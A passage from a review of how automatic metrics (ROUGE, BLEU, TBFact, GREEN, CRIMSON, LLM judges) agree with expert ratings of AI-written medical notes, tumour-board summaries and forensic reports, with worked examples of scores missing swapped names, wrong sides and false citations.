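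Chim and colleagues measured both ROUGE-1 and completeness, the share of the reference's atomic claims (factual statements that can be checked one at a time) that the generated note supports. Averaged over their four main prompt settings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most complete notes of the six models, at 0.80, but came fourth on ROUGE-1. Llama 3.1 8B had the least complete notes, at 0.62, and came third. Spearman's correlation between the two measures across the models is only 0.37. GPT-4o-mini produced the completeness scores and no clinician checked them, so errors in those scores may explain the low correlation. But both measures are supposed to capture how much of the reference a note recovers, and they should agree better than this if key content really did appear in exact terms.

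ROUGE-1 recall is still defensible for Chim and colleagues' purpose. They had a separate detector for leaked information and needed only a rough check that the more private notes kept the medical content. Recall cannot do more than that, because adding a friend's psychiatric history to a note does not lower its score.

### Diagnosis lists

The weakest correlations come from a task with very short outputs. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (2024), Croxford, Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT parts of 186 hospital progress notes and asked for the most likely diagnoses. Two senior physicians and two other medical professionals scored the 768 diagnoses for plausibility and specificity, and scored each list for omissions. The references were the diagnoses in the part of each note withheld from ChatGPT.

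ROUGE-L's Spearman correlation with the overall human score was 0.113. The best of the ten metrics, SapBERT, reached 0.185, but no metric was significantly better than ROUGE-L. SapBERT works like BERTScore but uses a language model trained on the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms. Four of the ten metrics correlated negatively with the human score. One of them was ClinicalBLEURT, which Ben Abacha and colleagues had trained on consultation notes. It had been their best detector of invented content in three of the four kinds of section.

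Croxford and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.109 to 0.118 for ROUGE-L's coefficient. This is about 32 times too narrow for 186 notes, the same discrepancy as in the first ReXVal analysis and probably for the same reason. A realistic interval is about −0.03 to 0.25, which includes zero. They also report that SapBERT's scores did not differ significantly from the human scores (p = 0.78). That test compares typical values, so a metric can show no significant difference while ranking the lists almost at random.

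Some of the disagreement probably comes from the task. The prompt asked for "direct and indirect" diagnoses, so the model could suggest a sensible possibility that the treating doctor never wrote down. A physician can give credit for it, but a metric that uses only the doctor's list scores it as wrong.

### Tumour boards

A tumour board is a regular meeting at which cancer specialists discuss patients and recommend treatment. Before each meeting, someone has to condense years of records into a short case summary. Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, had language models write these summaries and predict what the board would recommend. The cases came from a remote tumour board with patients from across the United States, a regional American cancer centre, and university hospitals in the United States and Germany. Clinicians,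 mostly oncologists, rated the outputs from 1 to 5.

Yim and colleagues compared the ratings with BLEU, ROUGE, an LLM judge (a large language model instructed to score texts) and their own metric, TBFact. TBFact works in steps:

1. A language model breaks the candidate and the reference into facts. Each fact has a core, such as a treatment, and may have attributes such as a date, a body part or a negation.
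2. The model checks each fact against the other text.
3. A fact earns one point if the other text supports all of it, half a point if it supports the core but not every attribute, and otherwise nothing.
4. The points for the candidate's facts, divided by their number, give precision. The reference's facts give recall in the same way, and F1 combines the two.

A wrong side or a missing "no" therefore removes a fixed share of the credit for one fact, however many words surround it. The table shows Kendall's correlation with the overall human rating.

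| Task and cancer type | BLEU | ROUGE | LLM judge | TBFact (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, mixed | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Summary, breast and lung | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Summary, chest | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Summary, skin | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Recommendation, breast and lung | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Recommendation, skin | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
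| Recommendation, lymphoma and prostate | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

The newer methods have at most a small lead on summaries. The highest coefficient for any summary, 0.26, means ranking about 63% of pairs correctly. ROUGE's 0.19 on the same skin cancer cases means about 60%. ROUGE did much better than TBFact on the chest cancer summaries, which had a strict limit of 999 characters.

The LLM judge is far ahead on recommendations. These texts are short, and the models often got them badly wrong. In one case, the board asked only for a biopsy of a lesion in the pelvis, and Google's Gemma model proposed radiotherapy and continued immunotherapy. The two highest coefficients should be discounted somewhat, because the raters in both of those datasets judged how well the output agreed with the board's actual decision, so they were comparing the same two texts as the judge. On the skin cancer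 recommendations, which an oncologist rated, the judge's coefficient was 0.26, no higher than on summaries.

No metric agreed well with the oncologists' ratings of the breast and lung summaries. Yim and colleagues found that 91% of the overall ratings were 4 or 5, so the ratings barely separated the candidates. Thirteen oncologists split the work, each writing references and rating candidates. Some gave high ratings to candidates that looked little like their own references. One wrote a detailed account of a patient with lung cancer, including scan measurements, a course of antibiotics and a bronchoscopy, then gave 5 out of 5 on every criterion to a candidate that left these out. The oncologist also wrote "haemoptysis" where the candidate had "hemoptysis", so even the patient's main symptom did not count as a match. In another case, the reference mentions a biopsy of the right upper lobe,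 but the candidate places the tumour in the left upper lobe. One of the two probably names the wrong lung, yet the oncologist who wrote the reference rated the candidate 5 for factual accuracy.

Yim and colleagues also had oncologists grade two of the datasets fact by fact. On the mixed cancers, GPT-4.1's summaries recovered only 46% of the reference's facts, yet oncologists gave them an average rating of 3.57 out of 5. The human count of recovered facts, which doesn't account for how much each fact matters, had a Kendall correlation of 0.28 with the overall rating. TBFact's correlation was 0.25, so better software for counting reference facts probably wouldn't raise the agreement much.

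In the same data, BLEU and ROUGE agreed slightly better than the LLM judge with the human count of recovered facts on the mixed cancers. BLEU reached 0.24 and ROUGE 0.21, compared with 0.19 for the judge's overall score and 0.58 for TBFact's recall. On the short chest cancer summaries, the order reversed and the judge did best.

When the reference is unreliable, the candidate can be checked against the source record instead. TBFact-RF measures what share of the candidate's facts the patient's record supports. On the skin cancer cases, its correlation with the ratings was 0.13 for summaries and 0.02 for recommendations, lower than ordinary TBFact on both. Gemma's recommendations scored 0.17 against the board's decisions and 0.61 against the records. The patient's history supported most of what it wrote, but it was not what the board had decided. Checking against the record can catch invented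 facts, but it can't show whether the candidate included the right facts.

### Six models ranked by radiologists

In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (2026), Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues asked six language models to summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients for the radiologist about to read their abdominal CT scans. Eighteen radiologists, in groups of three, agreed on scores for each of the 180 summaries. There were no reference summaries, so the team computed BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore against the records themselves, which were 2,000 to 4,600 words long.

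Borisov and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics are "poorly applicable" to the task. Their averages for the six models look kinder to BLEU than that:

| Model | BLEU | Completeness (1 to 5) | Summaries with information not in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 3.70 | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 3.93 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.10 | 3.17 | 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.09 | 3.87 | 73% |
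| Qwen3 32B | 0.08 | 2.57 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 2.30 | 60% |

BLEU and the radiologists' completeness scores rank the models in a similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.71. The correlation for METEOR is higher, at 0.94. All five metrics put Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom, as the radiologists did.

Six models are too few for firm conclusions. A random ordering of them would agree with the completeness ranking at least as well as BLEU does about 7% of the time (49 of 720 possible orderings). Five metrics and six criteria also give 30 correlations, and some will be high by chance. METEOR's correlation of 0.94 is less likely to be due to chance, since a random ordering would match that well less than 1% of the time, but it is also the highest of several correlations.

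Even if the agreement is real, length may be behind it, because scores against a source record favour longer summaries. A longer summary also has more room to be complete, and more room for invention. BLEU's correlation with the share of summaries containing information that was not in the record is 0.64, so the models with higher BLEU scores tended to invent more. The top model on BLEU did so in 90% of its summaries. (The rates are high enough to make one wonder whether the table reverses the scale, but Borisov and colleagues define 1 as containing such information.)

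They then tested LLM judges and measured agreement with the radiologists using Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. The best judge reached 0.73 for completeness, and they describe agreement on this criterion as moderate to high. But when *W* compares only two sets of scores, as it seems to here, unrelated scores give 0.5, and the equivalent Spearman correlation is 2*W* − 1. On that reading, 0.73 corresponds to a correlation of 0.46. For invented information, the six judges' values of *W* ran from 0.37 to 0.55, which correspond to correlations of about −0.26 to 0.10.

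## Forensic reports and evidence summaries

Doctors write clinical notes for other clinicians, who can usually ask the patient again or repeat a test when something looks wrong. Forensic reports go to investigators, lawyers and courts, who often can't repeat the examination, and one side in the case has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

### What a forensic report must do

For *ChatGPT, Llama, can you write my report?*, Michelet and Breitinger (2024) read guidelines and about a hundred student reports and identified six usual sections in a report on a seized phone or computer: introduction, items received, methodology, results, discussion and conclusion. The methodology section justifies each step of the examination and names the tools used. The results section presents the findings that help answer the prosecutor's questions, and the discussion explains what they mean and where the analysis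 could be wrong.

Every statement in a forensic report has to be traceable to evidence. A doctor can write that a patient smokes without saying how they know, but an examiner who writes that a phone was in Lausanne on a certain day has to cite the photo or Wi-Fi record that places it there. The examiner also can't claim more than the record shows. For example, a photo's GPS coordinates don't show who was holding the phone.

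Some reports also have to state how strongly the evidence supports an opinion. In an evaluative report, the examiner estimates how likely the findings would be under each competing explanation. Michelet and Breitinger tested language models on an invented case in which police suspect a Mr Sforza and a Mr Pressive of stealing the American Declaration of Independence. Suppose the reference for that case reads "the findings are more likely if Sforza held the phone than if Pressive did", and a candidate swaps the two names. The opinion now points to the other man, but ROUGE-1 is 1 because every word still matches. ROUGE-L is 0.86 and BLEU-4 is 0.69.

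Examiners must also report when a search finds nothing. Michelet and Breitinger gave Meta's Llama 2 model the prosecutor's instructions and asked it to write the introduction, which was meant to summarise the background and list the prosecutor's questions. Llama answered some of the questions instead. It wrote that Sforza had been in Iraq until March 2020 and added, "I can't find evidence of any illegal activity by either," although the prompt contained no data from the phones to search.

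GPT-3.5 did much better in the same experiment, although it sometimes left things out and once invented GPS coordinates. Michelet and Breitinger checked all the texts by hand and concluded that both models, now long out of date, could write first drafts of some sections, but that the drafts needed thorough proofreading.

American courts can also ask whether the method behind a piece of evidence is reliable. *ForensicLLM* (Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) lists the main criteria from the 1993 case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. An overlap score can't be converted into an error rate. For example, a BLEU of 0.95 doesn't mean that 5% of the statements are wrong.

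### BLEU and ROUGE for computer timelines

In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline analysis*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) nonetheless propose BLEU and ROUGE for testing language models on forensic timelines. These timelines list the dated events that software recovers from a device, such as file changes, logins and web visits, and a single disk can produce millions of them.

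They chose BLEU and ROUGE because both are widely accepted in translation and summarisation research and allow comparisons between models and tasks. They also wanted an automatic, reproducible procedure.

Studiawan and colleagues know that the metrics ignore meaning. Their example is that "He is 25" and "He was born in 2000" would get a low score despite giving the same information. With the second sentence as the reference, the first has a ROUGE-1 of 0.25 and a BLEU of 0. "He was born in 2001" is false, but it scores 0.80 and 0.67. (The two original sentences also agree only between the man's birthday in 2025 and his birthday in 2026. An examiner would have to check the date if his age mattered to the charge.)

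They addressed this by restricting the tasks, mostly to ones that ordinary software can solve. They also told the model which output format to use and wrote the references in the same format. Overlap is most defensible for this kind of output.

To build the test, the researchers recorded a short session on a virtual Windows 11 computer. The user downloaded Firefox, searched for information on SQL injection (a way of attacking databases), opened a tutorial and shut the computer down. The researchers extracted a timeline with the program Plaso and gave ChatGPT-4o about 2,000 lines of it. They ran each task with and without extra help, such as a list of keywords or a ready-made tool.

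| Task | BLEU without help | BLEU with help | ROUGE-1 without help | ROUGE-1 with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for specific terms | 0.847 | 0.847 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Find suspicious events | 0.147 | 0.945 | 0.144 | 0.997 |
| Summarise one type of event | 0.077 | 0.999 | 0.192 | 1.000 |
| Summarise all types of event | 0.001 | 0.743 | 0.171 | 0.786 |

In the search task, ChatGPT had to return every line that contained a given term. Formatting explains at least part of the gap between BLEU and ROUGE, because ChatGPT left out the commas between columns and added spaces. BLEU software usually counts a comma as a word, while the ROUGE software that Studiawan and colleagues used deletes punctuation before counting. (Their text also gives a BLEU of 1.000 for the search with help, but their table and later discussion match the 0.847 above.)

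Deleting punctuation can hide serious errors in a timeline. The ROUGE software turns both "+05:00" and "−05:00" into "05 00", so a timestamp with the wrong sign on its time zone would match perfectly, although the two times are ten hours apart. That difference could establish or disprove an alibi.

The low score for finding suspicious events reflects the choice of reference more than ChatGPT's performance. The reference contained events that matched seven keywords, which the researchers based on their own actions on the test computer, such as opening the registry editor. Without that list, ChatGPT searched for words like "delete", "malware" and "unauthorized". Studiawan and colleagues say that its answers may still be forensically relevant or correct, but they left expert review to future work. When ChatGPT had the list, BLEU rose to 0.945, and the remaining errors were mainly extra backslashes.

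The score for event summaries jumped from 0.077 to 0.999 because ChatGPT only had to run dftpl, a ready-made tool that extracts events such as the last shutdown from a timeline. Studiawan and colleagues had used the same tool to make the reference, which they then checked by hand. They describe the model as an automation agent that did not interpret the events, so the score shows that ChatGPT could install and operate a program.

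The 0.077 is also hard to interpret. Each entry in the reference has 12 fields, including an identification number and the name of the plugin that found the event. A one-sentence answer that correctly gave the time of the last shutdown would match very little of the reference.

When ChatGPT summarised all types of event with the tool, BLEU was 0.743. Studiawan and colleagues say it lost points because it listed the right events in a different order. Order can't be the whole reason, because ROUGE-1 ignores order and was only 0.786. They mention 14 event types, and eleven perfect scores and three zeros would average 0.786, so the output for some types may have been missing or unusable. An investigator would want to know whether events were missing or just reordered, because only missing events would do harm.

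For output in a fixed format, a program could compare entries field by field, in any order, and count how many are missing, extra or wrong. Those counts would also give the error rate a court may ask for. Studiawan and colleagues suggest metrics that ignore order as future work. They are also adding BERTScore, which should help with rewording but barely penalised wrong details in the tests on radiology reports.

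### Counting supported claims in phone reports

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, scored whole reports without using overlap. They gave three language models the evidence from two Android phones and asked for a forensic report on each, with references to the evidence. They instructed the models to use only the supplied evidence, avoid unsupported interpretation and state the limits of the evidence.

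Das and colleagues split the six reports into 612 atomic claims and compared each claim with the evidence records. Their labels were:

- *Supported*, if the evidence backs the claim.
- *Unsupported*, if the evidence neither backs the claim nor contradicts it.
- *Contradicted*, if the evidence conflicts with the claim.
- *Overstated or incomplete*, if the claim goes further than the evidence or leaves out a necessary qualification.
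- *Excluded*, if the text makes no factual claim worth checking.

They also checked every citation and counted how many of the facts that belonged in the report appeared in it. For the first phone, whose data is a public dataset of 2,192 evidence records, 27 facts belonged in the report.

| Model | Facts recovered | Claims | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
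| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27 of 27 | 203 | 46 (23%) | 168 of 189 (89%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 27 of 27 | 202 | 26 (13%) | 145 of 189 (77%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 of 27 | 142 | 56 (39%) | 0 of 135 (0%) |

All three reports are complete, so a measure that counted only missing facts would give them the same perfect score, although one has no valid citations and makes unsupported or contradicted claims three times as often as another.

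The second phone, which belonged to one of the researchers, tested whether the models would report findings when there were none. Under the researchers' rules, it held only technical and background records and no reportable facts, so a correct report would have said that there was nothing to report. The models still made 65 claims, of which 17 were excluded as having no substance. Of the other 48, the evidence supported eight and contradicted one, and 38 were unsupported. Das and colleagues note that the models often turned technical records into findings, although the presence of a file or timestamp does not establish who used the phone or why.

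Across both phones, 28% of the 595 substantive claims were unsupported (163) or contradicted (4). Some of the unsupported claims may be true, but a court can't rely on a claim just because it might be true. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor may be happy to read a correct remark that the reference left out.

The percentages are weak evidence about the best current models, because Gemini Flash-Lite is lightweight, Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, and each model wrote only one report per phone. Three doctoral researchers, all authors of the paper, labelled the claims. Their original and repeat labels agreed on 494 of the 612 claims (81%) before they settled the rest. Llama's zero may also make it look worse than it is. Das and colleagues explain that a citation can fail because it names a real record in the wrong form or because the record is not in the evidence, but they don't report how many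 of Llama's failed for each reason.

### Why overlap can't test a citation

To check whether a record supports a statement, someone has to read the record, and no overlap formula has a place for it.

Das and colleagues wrote and verified a reference report for each phone, so they could have computed overlap scores. But they used the reference reports only to help interpret what belonged in a report, and treated the evidence records as the final authority.

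In an invented example, the reference is "the account sent a message at 14:05 according to record 417", and record 417 does contain that message.

| Candidate | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| the account sent a message at 14:05 according to record **471** | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| the **suspect** sent a message at 14:05 according to record 417 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| the account sent a message at 14:05 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
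| record 417 shows a 14:05 message from the account | 0 | 0.20 |

The first candidate cites the wrong record. The second claims that a particular person sent the message, when the record shows only which account did. The third is true but has no citation, and the last is fully correct but gets by far the lowest scores. A false citation also gets a much higher BLEU score than a missing one, so a developer choosing between two programs by BLEU score might pick the one that makes up record numbers.

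A citation that matches the reference word for word raises the score, but several records can support the same statement. If a message is in both an app's database and the phone's notification log, the reference may cite one and the candidate the other, and the candidate loses points for a valid citation.

Overlap scores also mislead when there is nothing to report. Das and colleagues mark fact recall as "not applicable" for the second phone because there were no facts to recover. ROUGE would still produce a score from whatever wording the two reports shared, including routine text and statements that nothing was found.

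### Citations that match and claims that are wrong

ForensicLLM is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues trained to answer questions about digital forensics and cite research papers. They tested it on 2,244 questions with BERTScore, a similar metric called BGE-M3, and an LLM judge, but not BLEU or ROUGE.

They also had GPT-4o compare the citation in each answer with the papers the model had received as background. The authors, the title or both matched in 86.6% of answers, and neither matched in 300 answers.

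This test is stricter than any overlap metric, but it only checks that the cited paper was among those supplied, not that it supports the answer. It also can't catch mistakes in the papers. One forensic professional who tried the system reported that an answer was technically wrong because the cited paper described a tool incorrectly.

Thirty-two people, mostly researchers and forensic examiners, asked questions about two invented cases and rated the answers from ForensicLLM, plain Llama, and a version of Llama that received relevant papers but had no extra training. They rated the answers from −2 to 2, and Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues added up the ratings over 157 questions.

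| System | BERTScore (F1) | Usefulness | Correctness | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Llama | 0.887 | −5 | 17 | −23 |
| Llama with papers | 0.892 | 86 | 69 | 53 |
| ForensicLLM | 0.923 | 84 | 83 | 51 |

Plain Llama and the version with papers get nearly the same BERTScore, although participants found plain Llama useless and the version with papers useful. ForensicLLM scores well above both, but participants found it about as useful as the version with papers. Some of its lead may come from style, since GPT-4 wrote both its training answers and the reference answers in the test.

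The comparison is rough because the BERTScores and the ratings come from different questions, and three systems are too few for a correlation. The citation ratings are also doubtful. Many participants gave neutral ratings, probably because they didn't look up the papers, and participants reported ten times that they could not find a cited paper online.

### Causes of death

The largest study with forensic experts uses no automatic metric. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death analysis*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 118 real cases from a Chinese government library, removed the pathologists' reasoning and conclusions, and translated the rest into English. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 then each wrote an analysis and conclusion for every case.

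Two senior forensic pathologists, each with more than 15 years of experience, rated the results without knowing which model had written them. They scored the quality of the reasoning and the accuracy of the conclusion separately, from 1 to 5, using the original legally valid opinions as the standard.

The four models did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their conclusions, but they did in their reasoning, where DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than GPT-4o and Gemini, and o3 scored higher than Gemini. In court, a gap in the reasoning invites cross-examination even when the conclusion is correct. An overlap score for the whole text would combine the conclusion and the reasoning, and give more weight to the reasoning because it takes up more words.

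In one case, according to the file, tests had found no alcohol or common poisons in the dead person's body. An examiner should use such a result to rule out poisoning explicitly. The other models discussed the result, but Gemini didn't and got a 4 for reasoning. The omission would lower ROUGE recall slightly, but leaving out an equally long sentence unrelated to the cause of death would lower it by the same amount.

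In another case, Gemini described scrapes on the thighs, knees and left elbow as scalds from lying in hot water, although tissue samples had ruled this out. The mistake changes the mechanism of injury and could misdirect an investigation.

The pathologists found factual errors in 21 to 27 reports from each of the four models. The percentages printed beside these counts imply about 85 reports per model instead of 118, so the true error rate could be from 18% to 32%. All the reports date from June 2025, and newer models may do better.

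The two pathologists agreed more closely when scoring conclusions than when scoring reasoning. Fu and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the four models, kappa was 0.67 to 0.82 for conclusions and 0.50 to 0.58 for reasoning. The reasoning scores would therefore be a less reliable standard for judging an automatic metric.

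### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have correlated BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR with ratings by forensic examiners. Studiawan and colleagues report the metrics but no examiner ratings, while Fu and colleagues report examiner ratings but did not use the metrics.

The closest study to forensic reporting is about deepfakes, which are images that software has altered or created. In *FORGE*, Kundu, Jia and colleagues (2025) built a program that explains why an image looks fake, for example because the eyes are asymmetric. They scored its explanations against reference explanations using BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. After a 90-minute training session with an expert in image forensics, three graduate students also rated explanations of 300 images for accuracy, specificity and usefulness to an investigator.

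Kundu and colleagues did not correlate the ratings with the metrics, but their tables allow a comparison. These figures are for altered faces. The last column gives the share of explanations that describe an untouched part of the face as manipulated.

| System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating (1 to 5) | Blames an untouched part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 0.430 | 0.629 | 4.20 | 12.7% |
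| PaliGemma 2, trained on deepfakes | 0.377 | 0.563 | 3.49 | 28.9% |
| FakeShield | 0.395 | 0.598 | 2.96 | 36.4% |
| BLIP-TI | 0.408 | 0.609 | 2.94 | 41.2% |
| ForgerySleuth | 0.381 | 0.585 | 2.85 | 39.7% |

The best system comes first in every column, but the metric rankings and human rankings differ for the rest. The system that people ranked second has the lowest BLEU and ROUGE-L in the table. BLIP-TI, which is second on both metrics, wrongly identifies an untouched part of the face as altered in 41% of its explanations. On fully computer-generated images, people again preferred PaliGemma to FakeShield, although PaliGemma's BLEU and ROUGE-L were slightly lower.

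This is weak evidence against the metrics. It covers a handful of systems, and the students were not examiners. The scores come from the full test set, but the ratings come from a sample. An explanation of one image is also much simpler than a case report.

In *BenGER* (2026), by contrast, BLEU and ROUGE scores correlated with human grades on a legal task. The study tests how well language models solve problems in German law by applying rules to the facts of a case. Reviewers graded 45 solutions without knowing who had written them, and the Pearson correlation with the average grade was 0.70 for BLEU (95% interval about 0.51 to 0.82) and 0.68 for ROUGE. BLEU's correlation was also 0.70 within the 30 human solutions and within the 15 machine-written ones, so a simple difference between the two groups doesn't explain the result.

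That is better than BLEU did in most of the medical studies, possibly because a legal solution has to name the right rules in the right terms, which makes shared wording more informative. But the agreement may not hold for other legal problems. When *BenGER* compared ROUGE with an LLM judge instead of people, the correlation was 0.69 on one set of machine-written solutions, 0.52 on a second and 0.25 on a third. The last two sets contain more than 6,000 solutions each.

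For now, the case against using overlap metrics on forensic text rests partly on arithmetic and partly on evidence from medicine. A wrong record number or a swapped name lowers the score only slightly, whether the text is a radiology report or a witness statement. The medical evidence shows how badly this affects scores in practice, and includes the finding that BLEU and ROUGE rankings of individual reports often agree only weakly with experts' rankings.

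The effect of style is probably the finding that carries over best from clinical to forensic text. *ReXamine-Global* (2024) compared radiologists' reports with candidates in different styles and found that BLEU-2 correlated negatively with expert scores, at −0.20 to −0.48. Forensic laboratories also have their own formats. In the student reports Michelet and Breitinger read, some results sections grouped the evidence by type, some by date, and some by the question it helped answer.

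Overlap metrics detect omissions better than false statements in medical text, but that strength may matter less for forensic reports. In the reports on the first phone, none of the models omitted any of the 27 facts, and nearly all their errors were unsupported additions. If that pattern is typical, most errors in forensic reports are the kind that overlap metrics are worst at detecting.

The data to test this mostly exist. Fu and colleagues have 472 reports from four models, two pathologists' ratings of each, and the original opinions, which would need to be translated into English to serve as references. Computing BLEU and ROUGE for the reports would take little time. The scores should be compared with the ratings separately for reasoning and conclusions, and among the four reports on the same death, because some deaths are easier to explain than others.

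## How an LLM judge scores a report

An *LLM judge* scores a text, or picks the better of two, by following written instructions. Researchers propose it as a replacement for overlap metrics because a language model can respond to a sentence's meaning and not only its words. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) divides the instructions into three parts: the task, the texts the model needs, and the scoring criteria with the required output format. Some instructions also include a few example texts that people have already scored.

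### Four forms of judging

| Form | What the model receives besides the candidate | What it produces | Needs a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | A rubric, with the source record, a reference or both | A score for each criterion | No, but can use one |
| Choice between two texts | A second candidate, usually with the source record | The better text | No |
| Error count | A reference | A list of errors, sorted by type | Yes |
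| Claim check | The source record | A verdict on each atomic claim | No |

Cho and Choi (2025), in *Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics*, used rubrics with a reference. One of their two GPT scorers awards up to 100 points, and the other adds or subtracts fractions of a point for features such as sound causal reasoning. They prefer the second scorer partly because its scores were widely spread, but a wide spread doesn't show that a scorer is right. On one of their two tasks, the program that came last with both GPT scorers tied for the highest rating from the experts. (The experts' ratings of the five programs differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little for any scorer to predict.)

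Das and colleagues did a claim check by hand on the forensic phone reports. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an LLM judge agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of claim-check verdicts, while the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. A claim check starts from what the candidate contains, so it can't find omissions. TBFact therefore also checks the reference's facts against the candidate.

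LLM judges in radiology mostly count errors against a reference report, because a text-only model can't check a report against an X-ray. They therefore list a correct finding as false if the radiologist left it out of the reference.

### Comparing labels and findings

Before LLM judges, researchers tried metrics that extract the clinical content of both reports and compare only that. None of CheXbert's 14 labels records a side, so a report that puts a pleural effusion on the right instead of the left gets a perfect score. RadGraph does extract locations, but it treats two names for the same finding as different, and its score depends on how well the extraction program works. RaTEScore handles synonyms better because it turns each extracted medical term into an embedding and compares those. According to *RadSight*, it also gives some types of term more weight and lowers the score when one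 report affirms what the other denies. But incompatible terms such as "left" and "right" can have similar embeddings, and none of the three metrics accounts for how urgent a finding is. On RadJudge, the set of 30 difficult cases by Baharoon and colleagues, CheXbert and RaTEScore passed eight cases each and RadGraph passed five, and none of them passed a case about location.

### GREEN

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, replaced the extraction program with a language model that looks for errors. The model receives the reference, the candidate and a description of the six error types from ReXVal, such as a false finding or a wrong location. It writes an explanation, lists the clinically significant and insignificant errors of each type, and lists the findings on which the two reports match. Ordinary software then reads the counts from this output and computes

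$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

The score is 0 if no findings match. Insignificant errors have no effect on it.

To train GREEN's model, Ostmeier and colleagues collected 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, some matched at random and others made by deleting sentences or changing details. GPT-4 listed the errors in each pair, and the team trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to produce the same lists. On ReXVal, GREEN's count of significant errors differed from an individual radiologist's by an average of 1.02 per report, compared with 0.83 between two radiologists. GREEN deviated most on errors of location.

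Correct routine statements dilute an error in this formula, as they do in overlap metrics. A report that misses a pneumothorax scores 0.75 if it gets three other findings right and 0.90 if it gets nine others right, although the patient is in the same danger.

Ostmeier and colleagues also tested whether a model needs to list errors and apply a formula to judge a report. Two radiologists looked at 100 X-rays, each with two generated reports, and chose the better report. On the cases where they agreed, GREEN scored the preferred report higher 62% of the time, and the same formula with GPT-4's error lists did so 68% of the time. When GPT-4 chose a report directly, it matched the radiologists in 23% of cases. That is worse than chance, so many of its answers may not have named a winner. The sample is also small, and GREEN's 95% interval of 49% to 75% leaves open whether it beats chance.

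Pakull and colleagues found the same weakness in six newer open-weight models (which anyone can download) when they tested them on German hospital documents. They measured agreement with experts using Gwet's coefficient, which is on the same scale as kappa. Agreement was 0.62 to 0.87 for rubric scores and 0.52 to 0.88 for flagging errors in letters to patients, but only 0.20 to 0.50 for choosing between two discharge summaries. The form of judging may not explain the whole gap, because each form was tested on different documents and the rubric coefficient counts near misses as partial agreement.

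### CRIMSON

GREEN counts a missed pneumothorax and a missed rib anomaly as one error each if the model calls both significant. Baharoon and colleagues designed CRIMSON to weigh them differently. It works in three steps, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 doing the first two:

1. The model lists the abnormal findings in each report and ignores the normal ones. It gives each finding a weight $w$: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it should change the patient's care but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is worth recording but needs no action, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age.
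2. The model sorts the findings into matched, missing (only in the reference) and false (only in the candidate). For each matched finding, it looks for errors of description, such as a wrong side, size or severity. Each one that could change treatment costs 0.5, and the others cost nothing.
3. A formula combines the weights.

Under the instructions for the second step, a measurement error counts if it exceeds 2 mm for a lung nodule smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger nodule. Writing "small" instead of "large" also counts as an error, but writing "small" instead of "tiny" does not.

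Write $E_i$ for the total cost of the description errors in matched finding $i$, $F$ for the total weight of the false findings, and $W$ for the total weight of the findings in the reference. The credit for matched findings is

$$C = \sum_i w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + E_i}$$

and the raw score is

$$S = \frac{C - F}{W}$$

If $S$ is zero or more, it is the final score. If $S$ is negative, the final score is $-A/(1+A)$, where $A = F - C$, so the score stays above −1 however many findings the candidate invents. A missing finding has no separate term, but it adds to $W$ and not to $C$. When the reference has no findings of any weight, a candidate without false findings gets 1, and any other candidate gets $-A/(1+A)$ with $A = F$.

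For example, the reference might be "there is a moderate left pleural effusion with no evidence of pneumothorax". A moderate effusion has a weight of 0.5, so $W = 0.5$. We assume that a pneumothorax is urgent and has a weight of 1.

- The correct paraphrase matches the effusion without error, so $C = 0.5$ and the score is $0.5/0.5 = 1$.
- The candidate with the effusion on the wrong side has one description error, so $C = 0.5 \times 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25$ and the score is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$.
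- The candidate that drops "no" describes the effusion correctly but invents a pneumothorax, so $C = 0.5$, $F = 1$ and $S = -1$. Then $A = 0.5$ and the score is $-0.5/1.5 = -0.33$.

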